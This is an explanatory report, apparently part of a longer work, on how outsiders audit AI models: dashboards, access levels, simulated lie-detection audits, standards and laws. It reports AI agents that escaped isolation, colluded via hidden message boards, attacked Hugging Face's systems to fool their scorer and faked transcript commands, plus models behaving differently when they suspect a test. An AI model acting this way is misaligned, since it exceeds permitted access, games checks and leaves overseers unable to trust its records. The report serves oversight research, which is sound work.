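Neuronpedia has tried building something closer to an auditor's tool, an experiment with "Safety Dashboards" for specific models that Lin described in 2025. The team made a few changes to the steering interface to build a prototype for red-teaming, which means attacking a model to find its weaknesses. Lin thought it could easily have been extended to topics such as deception and violence, but gave no test results and named no regulator or newsroom that had used it.

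No regulator or newsroom appears to have publicly relied on a Neuronpedia page for a finding about a model, though some may have used one privately, for instance to decide what to ask a company. The technical barriers for a newsroom are low, since Neuronpedia lets other websites, including newspapers, embed its live feature pages.

A few examples suggest what reporters use instead. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) relied on CAISI's evaluation, as did TechRepublic and Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns*. Reporting on Llama 4 Maverick used leaderboard results and Meta's announcement. These sources all describe what a model does, which is usually what readers want to know.

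Reporters sometimes have only the developer's word for what a model can do. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported Z.ai's warning that GLM-5.3 was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that the company would hold back the weights for two weeks. Nobody outside Z.ai could have downloaded the model that day to check the claim, and no dashboard could have covered the model without the company's help.

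### Where the leads and the proof came from

| Finding | Source of the lead | Main confirmation | Role of a public dashboard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Villain features in Llama and Qwen | A comparison of original and fine-tuned copies | Switching the features off, and repeating the fine-tuning | Hosted the features afterwards |
| CCP feature in Qwen | Earlier research and a new crosscoder | Steering both models, and retraining the crosscoder | None reported |
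| Copyright refusals in gpt-oss-20b | A new crosscoder | Steering | None reported |
| CCP talking points in DeepSeek's answers | A government instruction to assess Chinese models | Counting answers, with American models for comparison | None reported |

Labels and example passages, the main contents of a dashboard page, helped in the two interpretability studies, but the researchers read them only after a comparison had reduced the number of features to examine. Llama's ten villain features made up about one in 13,000 of the features on the layer, and they stood out because they had changed. A dashboard that showed how each feature differs between two versions of a model could give similar leads to people who can't write code, but someone with both sets of weights would have to compute the differences first.

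Outsiders proved their findings by changing something in the model and measuring the effect, or by counting answers. Neuronpedia's steering tool allows only small experiments. Removing ten features from a fine-tuned model and grading hundreds of answers requires a private copy of the model and some code. Counting answers takes less expertise but requires a good set of questions and a way to run the right model.

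The evidence on CCP alignment comes closest to combining the two approaches. Jiralerspong and Bricken's crosscoder study found a CCP alignment feature in both a DeepSeek model and Qwen, and CAISI found that DeepSeek's answers repeated CCP narratives. These findings match only loosely, because the crosscoder study used an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model built on Qwen, while CAISI tested DeepSeek's main models. To connect them, someone would have to put CAISI's questions to the smaller model in both languages, turn the feature down, and count how many of the CCP narratives disappeared.

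## How much access different audit questions need

How much access an auditor needs depends on the question. CAISI could measure how often DeepSeek repeated CCP talking points by reading its answers, but the researchers who found the CCP feature in Qwen needed the model's weights. The value of a dashboard also depends on the question. It shows more than a chat window, but its publisher does most of the analysis.

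### What outputs alone can't establish

Casper and colleagues argue that black-box access is not enough for a rigorous audit. Their most basic reason is that a limited number of tests can reveal failures but can't rule them out. Even if the airline's assistant answers 10,000 refund questions correctly, another wording could still produce a false answer. Black-box tests also don't reliably find backdoors (hidden triggers that someone has trained into a model), because ordinary test questions rarely contain the trigger.

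An auditor can still estimate an upper limit on how often failures happen in normal use. If 10,000 randomly chosen conversations contain no false answer, the true rate is probably below 0.03% (the 95% limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of conversations). That may be all the airline's customers need to know. But it gives little assurance against someone who searches for the one wording that makes the assistant approve a fraudulent refund.

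Black-box results also depend heavily on which questions the auditor asks. A developer who learns the questions in advance can train the model to pass without fixing the underlying fault. The auditor can't tell whether a good answer came from the model or from a filter. Asking the model to explain itself doesn't help much, since its explanations often don't match how it reached the answer.

Watching what a model does may also be getting less reliable. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that let monitors catch a misbehaving model are weakening. Models may behave differently when they suspect a test, and some of this awareness never appears in their text. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic's review of the internals of Claude Mythos 5.2, one of its newest models,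 linked awareness of a test to a specific choice in 43% of audit transcripts. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little idea of how the model would have behaved without that awareness, so even white-box access has not settled how much the awareness changes behavior.

### What deeper access adds

With white-box access, an auditor can calculate which changes to a prompt would push the model towards a bad answer. The resulting prompts often look like gibberish that no human tester would think to type. Casper and colleagues note that several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 were found by running this kind of search on an open model and then trying the prompts on the closed ones. Released weights can therefore help an auditor test a model whose weights are private.

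The auditor can also search for small changes to the model's activations, rather than to its prompt, that make it misbehave. Some faults are easier to find this way because the model's internals represent concepts more abstractly than its input does. A thorough search that finds nothing is better evidence of safety than a list of prompts the model handled well, though these methods are still developing.

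Interpretability can sometimes provide evidence that a problem is absent. Suppose an auditor worries that a model flatters conservative and liberal users differently. Outputs can provide only examples for or against this. But if no classifier could identify a user's revealed politics from the model's activations, the model would have little basis for tailoring its answers. This argument will rarely rule out the problem in practice, because a large chat model's activations almost certainly encode a user's stated politics, and a classifier might fail only because it was poor. Still, the example shows what an auditor could gain from training their own classifier.

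Fine-tuning tests for abilities that safety training has suppressed but not removed. A small number of harmful examples can bring them back.

Outside-the-box access lets auditors answer questions about the developer. Training records might show that the people who rated the model's answers came from one narrow group, which would suggest biases to test for. Internal test reports let auditors concentrate on what the company didn't check. Audits of widely used training datasets have found child abuse material that earlier reviewers had missed. An auditor needs the company's documents to find out whether it ignored a warning, because the model's activations wouldn't show this.

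Some reviewers have only this kind of access. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* solely from an internal Anthropic report. They work at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact their review, but it made no redactions and they did not change their conclusions. They could assess the company's reasoning about its model but couldn't test the model, which is the reverse of a dashboard user's position.

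### What a dashboard supplies

The table compares what Neuronpedia offers with the techniques that Casper and colleagues match to different kinds of access. Neuronpedia is a favorable example of a dashboard, and a site that only displayed feature pages would score lower.

| Technique | On a dashboard | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Sets of test questions | In part | Visitors can query the models that the site runs live, within hourly limits |
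| Attacks written by hand | Supplied | Visitors can type their own prompts into those models |
| Attacks found by trial and error, or borrowed from another model | In part | Visitors can try them, but the limits slow down an automated search |
| Attacks guided by token probabilities | In part | Some tools show the likeliest next words |
| Attacks guided by gradients | Lacking | The site doesn't provide gradients |
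| Attacks on activations | In part | Visitors can steer by hand but can't search for the most harmful direction |
| Interpretability research | In part | Visitors see the results of other people's research on selected layers |
| Fine-tuning | Lacking | The site runs fixed copies of each model |
| Copying the weights | Lacking | Anyone can download a released model's weights elsewhere |
| Reviewing methods, training data or source code | Lacking | These are with the developer |
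| Planning tests around the developer's own results | Lacking | These are with the developer |

A dashboard fully supports only one technique, which is also available in an ordinary chat window. The dashboard adds steering and a view of some internals, but neither lets the auditor search systematically for failures.

Casper and colleagues also describe "de facto white-box" access, in which auditors run any analysis they like on the developer's computers but can't copy the weights. As with a dashboard, the model stays on someone else's machine, but auditors with de facto white-box access choose the analysis. For example, they could train a classifier on the airline's own conversations or look for the prompts most likely to produce a false refund rule.

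The 2024 paper surveys what each kind of access makes possible, so it doesn't measure how much that access improves an audit. A technique that greater access makes possible may still not help the auditor. In AuditBench, for example, the best tools needed only black-box access.

### Measuring what access is worth

*Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) used simulated audits to measure how much access different audit questions need. Goyal, Cen and Ho argue that people who dispute model access neglect the other things an auditor needs. One of their examples is the external investigation of OpenAI agents that had broken into systems at the AI company Hugging Face. Three researchers had six days at OpenAI's offices to answer seven questions agreed in advance, and they couldn't query the main model involved.

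In each simulation, the auditor was a probe, a small neural network that the researchers trained on cases with known answers. They varied three resources:

- **Access:** the model's output alone, then a numerical score or token probabilities, then the activations of one layer after another, working back from the output towards the input.
- **Data:** the number of queries to the model.
- **Compute:** the number of parameters in the probe.

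They trained the probe 64 times for each combination and recorded how well it did on new cases. If P is the best result for a given combination, a level curve joins all the combinations that give the same result, c:

P(access, data, compute) = c

The curve works like a contour line on a map, which joins places at the same height. An auditor can make up for having less of one resource with more of another where the curve slopes, but adding a resource makes no difference where the curve runs parallel to that resource's axis.

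For example, one of the audits tried to detect lies told by Gemma 3 27B. It scored probes by AUROC, a ranking score like AxBench's detection score, where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1. The largest probe averaged 0.932 with 3,000 replies and their token probabilities but no activations, and 0.930 with only 100 replies but one layer of activations. An auditor who couldn't get that layer could have made up for it with about 30 times as many replies. With Qwen 2.5 72B, that many extra replies didn't make up for the missing layer, since 3,000 replies without activations gave 0.884, while 100 replies with one layer gave 0.983.

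These curves are for people who write the rules for audits. Drawing one requires every level of access and the right answers, which a real auditor wouldn't have. The scores are minimums, because a better-designed probe might score higher with the same resources.

### Estimating unequal treatment

The first simulated audit estimated a fairness gap, the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups:

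gap = |average for group A − average for group B|

Goyal and colleagues trained 1,650 small classifiers with gaps of various sizes. The probe estimated the gap from between 4 and 100 queries. With reasonably large probes, more queries reduced the average error by 0.04 to 0.10. Larger probes reduced it by 0.02 to 0.10, depending on the number of queries. Full access to the activations reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03.

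These results may somewhat exaggerate the benefit of larger probes. With 100 queries, the input was so long that the smaller probes had only one or two neurons in each layer, which nobody would choose for a real audit.

It makes sense that queries matter most here, because the gap is a difference in the model's outputs. Suppose the council's housing assistant tells 70% of one group of residents that they qualify for benefit, and 60% of another. An auditor who simply counted the answers to 50 residents from each group would have a margin of error of about 0.19, nearly twice the true gap of 0.10. With 1,000 from each group, the margin would fall to about 0.04. The auditor could get those 2,000 replies from Neuronpedia in a little over eight hours, without using its feature pages, if Neuronpedia ran the same model with the same instructions.

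### Catching substituted answers

A developer could cheat in such an audit by returning the model's answer to a different question. The second simulation tested whether a probe could detect this in small yes-or-no classifiers. For each query, the cheating developer found a similar input that produced the opposite answer with about the same confidence, and sent that answer instead.

With only the yes-or-no answers, the probe's AUROC was 0.50, no better than guessing, regardless of its size or number of queries, because a "yes" looks the same whichever input produced it. On average across the other resources, adding the model's numerical score raised AUROC by 0.08, and adding the layer nearest the output raised it by another 0.06. The middle layer added almost nothing. The layer nearest the input added 0.05, probably because it preserved details of the input that later layers had discarded.

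Those gains bring the average to only about 0.69, although that average includes auditors with a single query, who did little better than chance. Extra queries helped up to about 100 per model. Careless cheating was much easier to catch. When the developer picked the nearest input with the opposite answer and didn't match the confidence, auditors could detect the cheating almost perfectly from the numerical score alone.

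This result is the clearest evidence against black-box audits, because no amount of data made up for the missing access. But it assumes the developer gives the auditor the real activations from the substituted input. Goyal and colleagues think faking consistent activations across several layers would be harder than changing an answer, but they did not test a developer who tried to fake them.

If the weights are public, an auditor can do a simpler check by running the query on them and comparing the answers. For a classifier with no randomness, a single mismatch would reveal the substitution. For a chat model, the auditor would need the operator's settings and a statistical comparison of many answers. A dashboard's activations wouldn't help in either case, because they come from the website's copy of the model, not from whatever produced the company's answer.

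### Detecting lies

The third simulation used four released chat models, including Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B. The models had judged simple statements such as "Bishkek is a name of a city", sometimes after an instruction to deceive the user. When told to deceive, Llama said that Bishkek is a traditional Kyrgyz dish. A reply counted as a lie if the model had received that instruction and wrongly answered a question that it otherwise answered correctly. The probe's input included the question and the reply but not the instruction.

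Giving the auditor one layer of activations, the one nearest the output, raised AUROC by 0.13 on average. Each additional layer added 0.01 or less. Going from 100 to 3,000 replies added about 0.17 without activations and 0.06 with them. A probe 25 times larger added at most 0.035. On average, an auditor with 3,000 replies and no activations still did slightly worse (0.90) than an auditor with 100 replies and one layer (0.92). With 3,000 replies and one layer, AUROC was 0.98.

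With the reply text alone, a small probe scored 0.91 on Gemma but only 0.78 on Mistral Small 3.1 24B. Using all the layers together added 0.08 for Gemma and 0.21 for Mistral. An access rule based on tests of Gemma could therefore give someone auditing Mistral too little access.

Logistic regression, a standard statistical technique that runs easily on a laptop, worked about as well as the best neural probe for reading the activations in almost every case. Collecting the activations was harder because someone had to run the original models on large graphics processors.

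### When the kind of lie changes

Goyal and colleagues then tested the same probes on other kinds of lies without retraining them. For probes using all the layers and 3,000 training replies, the average AUROC fell from 0.99 to 0.67. The table shows the results for each model where data were available.

| New kind of lie | Llama | Mistral | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a wrong answer to a dangerous question | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.74 | not tested |
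| Denying knowledge, compared with all honest replies | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.87 | not tested |
| Denying knowledge, compared with honest denials | 0.62 | 0.69 | 0.62 | not tested |
| Describing itself falsely | 0.81 | not tested | not tested | 0.79 |

In the first three rows, the user states a harmful purpose and the model lies to withhold what it knows. For wrong answers to dangerous questions, the probes for Llama and Mistral did no better than chance, although they were nearly perfect on the lies they were trained on. The Qwen probe scored 0.87 for denying knowledge, but that score compares denials with honest replies that include admissions such as "Yes". When every reply was a denial, the score dropped to 0.62.

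The probes probably learned to detect both the lie and something about the instruction to deceive. That instruction wasn't part of the probes' input, but it was in the model's context when it replied, so the activations could carry traces of it. This would explain why Llama's probe did best on false self-descriptions, where the model had sometimes also been instructed to lie. If the airline's assistant had learned to mislead customers from old sales conversations, its context would contain no such instruction.

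Giving the probe more information sometimes made it worse at recognising new lies. On wrong answers to dangerous questions, the probes for Llama and Mistral did better with token probabilities alone than with any activations. For probes with activations, increasing the training data from 100 to 3,000 replies lowered the average score on new lies by 0.015 to 0.028, even though the score on familiar lies rose. More data still helped in four of the 11 combinations of model and test set.

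These results are a serious problem for any fixed "deception" gauge, including one that passed a good test when its publisher built it. The gauge would look the same to a visitor whether it was reading a familiar kind of lie or an unfamiliar one. To see how much this matters, suppose a publisher sets the alarm so that 2% of honest replies trigger it, and that the gauge's readings for honest replies and for lies follow bell curves of equal width. If A is the AUROC, then:

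share of lies caught = Φ(√2 × Φ⁻¹(A) − 2.05)

Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. The gauge catches about 89% of lies when A = 0.99 and about 8% when A = 0.67. At A = 0.67, if one reply in 1,000 were an unfamiliar lie, only about 0.4% of the replies that triggered the alarm would be lies.

The detector could do worse in practice, because AUROC measures only how well its scores rank lies above honest replies. On unfamiliar conversations, all the scores might shift up or down, and a fixed threshold would then flag too many replies or almost none. To find out, an auditor has to collect examples of the kind of lie that matters and test the detector on them.

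### Whether one layer is enough

The lie-detection results could encourage a developer to offer auditors only one layer of activations. There is a reasonable case for this, since one layer provided nearly all the benefit and reveals much less about the model than the weights do.

Later layers added little partly because the probe already scored 0.98, which left at most 0.02 to gain. With 100 replies there was more room for improvement, but the later layers still added little. The largest probes averaged 0.924 with one layer and 0.941 with all of them.

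A stronger objection is that the result comes from one kind of question. The layer nearest the input helped to detect substituted answers, and deeper layers also helped in the lie-detection test on Mistral. Goyal and colleagues tested activations but not gradients, fine-tuning, training data or internal documents, so their results don't show that auditors can do without these other kinds of access. They cite the 2025 auditing game, in which a team with the weights and training data found the model's hidden objective and the team with only an API did not. One failed team is weak evidence, and the training data may have helped more than the weights.

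Treating the result as evidence for dashboards would be a bigger mistake. The simulated auditors received the activations for thousands of replies, with the lies labeled, and trained their own probes. A dashboard with fixed analyses allows none of this. It might show a few features from one layer, with labels that someone wrote for another purpose. Neuronpedia's pages for Llama 3.3 70B cover layer 50 of 80, and the experiments never tested a middle layer by itself.

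### Whether freedom of analysis matters more

Another reading is that auditors benefit more from choosing how to analyse what they see than from seeing more of the model. AxBench provides the fairest comparison because the depth of access stayed the same. In it, SAE features detected concepts much better when the researchers chose the features using examples instead of labels.

The lie-detection results support the same conclusion. A probe with access to every tested layer, but trained on a different kind of lie from the one it was tested on, averaged 0.67. A probe that saw only the text of the replies, but was trained on 100 examples of the kind being tested, averaged 0.70, and with 3,000 examples it reached 0.86. The comparison is rough because some kinds of lie are harder to detect than others. For example, when the model replies with a single letter, the text contains almost nothing to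 analyse. Even so, an auditor who knows what kind of lie to look for may do better with a transcript and a good set of examples than with a ready-made probe that reads the whole model.

Letting auditors train their own probes is not always enough. In the substituted-answer test, auditors without access to the model's internals did no better than guessing, even though they could train a probe of any size on as many queries as the researchers allowed. Goyal and colleagues did not compare auditors who could train a probe with auditors who had to use someone else's on the same task. Researchers could easily make this comparison by giving both groups the same activations and the same new kind of lie.

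The evidence so far suggests that some questions need internal access, but that once an auditor has some, being able to train a probe on relevant examples usually helps more than access to another layer. The airline's auditor could create those examples using the same method that produced the lie-detection data. They would ask the assistant about refund rules in neutral terms and keep the questions it answers correctly. Then they would ask the same questions in the voice of a customer demanding money back and collect the answers that become false. Those answers are better candidates for lies than ordinary mistakes, because the model has already answered the same questions correctly.

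With one layer of activations for these replies, the auditor could train a probe in an afternoon and test it on examples held back from training. Someone who can write code could try the same with feature values from Neuronpedia's API, if the site covers the right model, but an SAE may have discarded the part of the activation that distinguishes the lies. The auditor should therefore ask the airline for raw activations on test cases they choose themselves before asking for a dashboard that covers more layers.

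## Access for auditors in standards, laws and bills

The airline can refuse an auditor's request for raw activations. The auditor's options then depend on the contract, the standards behind it, and the law. Most recent standards and laws on access were written for companies that develop the most advanced models, so they fit a refund assistant built on Gemma poorly.

### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues define frontier AI auditing as outside verification of a developer's safety and security claims, "based on deep, secure access to non-public information". Assessing a model only from a public dashboard does not meet this definition. They accept that such outside assessments have value, but warn that public information can mislead and may not reveal major risks.

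Their proposals also leave out most of the cases where a dashboard is useful. They focus on models that have private weights and perform no more than a year behind the best available. Gemma 3 meets neither condition. They don't discuss companies, such as the airline, that build products on someone else's model without significantly extending it, though they say an audit of such a company would be fully credible only if someone had also audited the underlying model.

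Within that scope, they propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much confidence an audit's conclusion deserves. Each level includes the access given at the levels below it.

| Level | Access and time | What it can detect | What it can miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Several versions of one model through an API, and a few internal documents, for weeks or a few months | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal, and glaring gaps in safeguards | Abilities that take skill to bring out, and any deliberate concealment | $300,000–600,000 |
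| AAL-2, moderate | Grey-box access, internal safety documents, samples of logs and staff interviews, for months | Negligence, cherry-picked results, and practice that departs from policy | Hidden training runs and long-running concealment | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | White-box access to all models, training data, and authority to examine anything, for years | Most concealment, including major undisclosed training runs | Sophisticated deception that corrupts the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
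| AAL-4, very high | Continuous checks by several independent teams, down to the hardware, with unannounced inspections | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new ways of evading the checks | Several million dollars a year |

Brundage and colleagues call the cost estimates very uncertain. They recommend AAL-1 for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026, they considered AAL-3 very difficult and AAL-4 infeasible.

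The two lower levels differ mostly in how much the auditor relies on the company's word. At AAL-1, the auditor largely accepts the company's statements. At AAL-2, the auditor reruns a sample of the company's tests to see whether the company conducted them as described, and checks that the model under examination is the one customers use. The auditor also starts to use the model's internals, for instance to investigate whether it is deliberately underperforming on tests.

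Dashboard access isn't simply a lower level of access than AAL-1, because a visitor to Neuronpedia can see activations, which an AAL-1 auditor normally can't. But unlike the visitor, the AAL-1 auditor can switch off the safety filters, compare several versions of the model, and ask key staff who decides what. Most of the failures in the table's third column are failures of the company rather than patterns in a network.

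Brundage and colleagues want conclusions at every level to list the conditions they depend on, such as the model version and the safety settings, and to lapse if those conditions change. A journalist could adopt this practice for free by recording the model version, layer, SAE and date behind any dashboard reading.

### Three levels of access

*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, by Charnock and colleagues, addresses a gap in the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary document that companies can sign to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. The Code provides for outside evaluators to have "appropriate" access but doesn't specify what that means in practice. It says that access may follow "best practice", "the state of the art" or "more innovative" methods, and Charnock and colleagues match an access level to each of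 these terms.

| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time | Term in the Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box, including versions without safety training, and the model's written reasoning | System prompt, topics left out of the training data, brief statements about internal tests, details of safeguards | At least 20 business days | Best practice |
| AL2 | Also fine-tuning, token probabilities and the responses of safety filters | Also tool configurations, randomness settings and a detailed account of how the company ran its tests | At least 20 business days | State of the art |
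| AL3 | Also all activations and gradients, and fine-tuning towards a goal of the evaluator's choice | Also a breakdown of the training data, and full internal test reports | More than 20 business days | More innovative |

These access levels describe what an evaluator receives and are separate from the assurance levels, which describe how far to trust the result. A team with the complete weights for five weeks could have AL3 access and still fall well short of AAL-3, which requires years of monitoring and the authority to examine anything the company does.

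The mapping to the Code is the researchers' own interpretation, and they acknowledge that others may read the Code differently. It is also somewhat circular. They placed fine-tuning and token probabilities at "state of the art" partly because companies had already offered them to some outsiders, and white-box access at "more innovative" because no outside evaluator had tried it on a closed model. If companies began offering less access, a standard based on their usual practice could become weaker too.

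In practice, evaluators have had even less time than AL1 provides. Outside evaluators had about a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release in 2025, compared with the Code's 20 business days. In one to three weeks, an evaluator can usually only run existing tests. Designing a new test or repeating one that failed takes longer. Charnock and colleagues note that longer access also has drawbacks for the company, which may have to delay a release or may change the model so much in those weeks that the evaluators test the wrong version.

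An auditor who downloads Gemma has nearly everything in the table's model column for AL3, for as long as they like and without asking anyone. They may still have less information than AL1 provides, because the download doesn't include Google's account of its internal tests. It also lacks the airline's system prompt and filters. Charnock and colleagues argue that the different kinds of access generally can't replace one another, so the auditor can't make up for the missing documents by studying the weights more closely.

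AEF-1, a separate standard that sets minimum conditions for outside evaluations, calls for enough technical access to assess the characteristics being evaluated. This is vaguer than a list, but it suits the airline's case better because the auditor can start from the refund claim and work out what access is needed to check it.

### What the law provides

The EU AI Act gives its strongest access rights to a regulator. Under Article 92, the European Commission's AI Office can evaluate a general-purpose model to check compliance when the company's documents are not enough, or to investigate systemic risks (large-scale risks from the most capable models). The Commission can request access through an API or other technical means, including source code, and can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation. A company that refuses faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover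 or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission has been able to impose these fines since August 2026.

Neither an auditor working for the airline nor a journalist can invoke Article 92, but either could send their dashboard findings to the AI Office and hope that it investigates. A reading that anyone can reproduce is more useful for this than a confidential tip, even if the reading proves little by itself.

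The Act exempts developers from preparing certain technical documents for regulators and for companies building on a model if they publish its weights under a free and open-source licence, along with information on its architecture and use. The exemption doesn't cover models with systemic risk, and all developers must still publish a summary of their training data. Lawmakers presumably thought openness made some paperwork unnecessary, but auditors learn different things from the weights than from the documents.

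The Code's terms for outside evaluators apply to models with systemic risk. Once such a model is on the market, signatories promise evaluators access to its most capable version, the version with the fewest safety measures, and the written reasoning of both. The Code lets companies provide this access by publishing the weights, among other ways. Published weights would give evaluators more than any dashboard does, but a company that published only the finished chat model would still have to give evaluators the less restricted version.

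California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, relies on disclosure. Large developers must publish a safety framework and, when they release a new frontier model, report how much outside evaluators were involved in assessing its catastrophic risks. The law doesn't require an outside audit or give auditors any right of access. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and due to take effect in January 2027, takes much the same approach, with safety frameworks, incident reports and a new state office to oversee them. It doesn't give outside auditors a general right to examine a model either.

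Neither state law exempts a model because its weights are public. What matters more for dashboards is size. SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, and the EU presumes systemic risk above 10²⁵. A common estimate of training compute is:

operations ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of training tokens

Gemma 3 27B has 27 billion weights, and Google trained it on about 14 trillion tokens, so its estimated training compute is 6 × (2.7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.4 × 10¹³), or about 2.3 × 10²⁴ floating-point operations. That is less than a quarter of the EU threshold and about a fortieth of California's. Most models on Neuronpedia are no bigger, so the legal provisions for outside evaluators mostly concern models that the site doesn't cover.

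### The bills in Congress and the White House accord

Three federal proposals would go further. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them as they stood on 4 December. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up tests for advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

| Proposal | Who would examine the models | What the government could do |
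|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent verification organisations | Block dangerous models, but without binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | Refuse approval, which a developer would need before releasing an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators working inside the companies | Set safety standards, block a release, and limit how fast capabilities grow |

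The SAFE AI Act would do the most to reveal what outsiders can't see. Its evaluators would test models before release and before a company used them internally, where public dashboards can't monitor them. The drawback is that, although the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, most of the other measures would take 18 months to start.

A regulator can order a company to switch off a model on its own servers, but it can't recall copies that people have already downloaded. If a developer plans to publish its weights, only a check before release can fully prevent harm. The MONITOR Act's approval requirement and the SAFE AI Act's early testing therefore suit such models better than a power to act after release. Outsiders can keep examining a published model whether or not the government does.

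None of this is law. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in mid-September that none of the 11 bills had reached the House floor, including one that would require outside audits of advanced AI developers.

In the meantime, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX, which signed an accord with President Trump on 29 September, have voluntarily agreed to hire external safety auditors by 31 December. *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026) reports that there is no penalty for missing the date. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that deadlines for control standards and board reviews follow in January. Auditors hired before the standards exist will need good contracts, since the contracts will largely determine what they can see.

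### Six days at OpenAI

The investigation of the Hugging Face breach is the best recent example of the access outsiders can get by agreement. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws, and it meant to keep the AI agents isolated from one another and from the internet. About 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face's systems. Many had received tasks that were accidentally impossible, and they were looking for a way to fool the program that scored them.

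METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is the outside investigators' own account of their work at OpenAI. Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, worked at OpenAI's offices for six days in total. The original plan was two days, but OpenAI invited them back twice after they pointed out gaps in the data.

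Those extra visits changed what the investigators found. At first they had about 285 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. Transcripts picked that way would be a poor guide to what the rest of the agents were doing. On the last visit they received 1,196 transcripts, picked by a simple search for agents that had used the message board. Allowing for overlap, the two sets came to about 1,300. The investigators also learned on that visit that "PHASEONE", a term that appeared often in the messages, was an agent's name and not a project phase, as they had thought. It usually meant an agent that had organised much of the others' work.

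The investigators couldn't run the main model involved, which OpenAI describes as an internal-only research model responsible for much of the activity. OpenAI told them that it had deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident, and that its own researchers couldn't use it either. That may well have been a sensible precaution, but it meant nobody could recreate the situation to see whether the model would do the same again. The investigators did have the other model involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, and relied on it to help read the transcripts, some of which were many millions of tokens long.

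METR's team couldn't search OpenAI's systems themselves but could request data, which OpenAI often supplied. They also spoke in some depth with nine of the company's researchers. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, and the team used about $400,000 worth. That amount covered only computing, but it falls within Brundage and colleagues' cost estimate for an entire AAL-1 audit.

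The agreement limited the scope of the investigation as well as the investigators' access. Six of the seven questions resembled ones that METR had proposed for such investigations, on matters such as the agents' instructions, reasoning and attempts at concealment. OpenAI asked for the seventh, on whether the design of the test had contributed to the misconduct. The agreement excluded questions about how the behaviour had arisen in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, and how well OpenAI's safeguards and its own investigation had worked. The agreement covered only 26 June to 13 July, although agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May and continued to compromise OpenAI's own systems after 13 July.

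OpenAI published a 37-page report on the same day that outside investigators published their 91-page one, according to Fortune (2026), but only OpenAI's covered the whole incident, from before the attack to the days after it. The investigators had neither seen OpenAI's report nor agreed to check it, so the public has only the company's account of much of the incident.

OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the investigators' report. OpenAI limited them to 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, so they paraphrased others. METR states that OpenAI removed nothing else important to the conclusions, except where noted in the report. Readers can't check this, but it is more informative than no statement, and the report marks many of the omissions.

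Even the evidence the investigators received was partly unreliable, because the agents had worked out how to make a transcript show one command while they ran another. At least 96 transcripts, about 7%, contained such fakes. All the fakes the investigators noticed were small tests, but they couldn't rule out having missed better ones.

The investigation doesn't fit any of the assurance levels. It lasted six days, shorter than a typical AAL-1 audit, and the investigators couldn't query the model, as an AAL-1 auditor could. But they saw private reasoning and questioned staff, which AAL-1 only partly allows. The investigation was still valuable because it established how the agents had cooperated and why they joined in, which a test of a public model could not have shown.

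The day before it reached its agreement with OpenAI, METR set out what a thorough investigation would require. According to The Decoder, investigators would need to run every model involved and reproduce its behaviour, have complete transcripts or the environments in which the agents worked, interview staff, and search the training data for similar incidents. At OpenAI, the team had most of the transcripts and the interviews, but it lacked access to the main model, and the seven questions did not cover training.

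No law obliged OpenAI to invite anyone. Goyal and colleagues point out that SB 53 didn't require a report of the breach either. The law defines a critical safety incident narrowly, around death, injury and catastrophic risk from behaviour outside a test, and the behaviour in this breach began during a test.

### The dispute over depth

Companies have real reasons to limit access. Someone with only API access can sometimes recover a model's training data or train a cheaper imitation on its answers. Token probabilities can reveal details of a model's size and design. An evaluator given a version without safety training could use it to plan a cyberattack, or lose it to someone who would. Charnock and colleagues consider leaks by evaluators unlikely, but add that an evaluator who works for several companies might unintentionally pass one company's methods to another.

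A more ordinary objection is that outside access takes up staff time. OpenAI's researchers had to answer the outsiders' questions and assemble data for them while still conducting their own investigation. Companies also need people to set up secure rooms, temporary accounts and logs of who looked at what, and the few people with the right experience may be busy. Charnock and colleagues suggest standard terms and one staff member to coordinate each evaluation, as companies in other industries do.

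Auditors reply that restrictions make them miss things, such as dangerous abilities that only fine-tuning would bring out. Restrictions can also cause false alarms, because evaluators with less time and context are less able to rerun a worrying test and find that it was a fluke. The simulated audits in the previous section support the auditors on some questions and the companies on others, so neither side can settle the dispute with a general rule.

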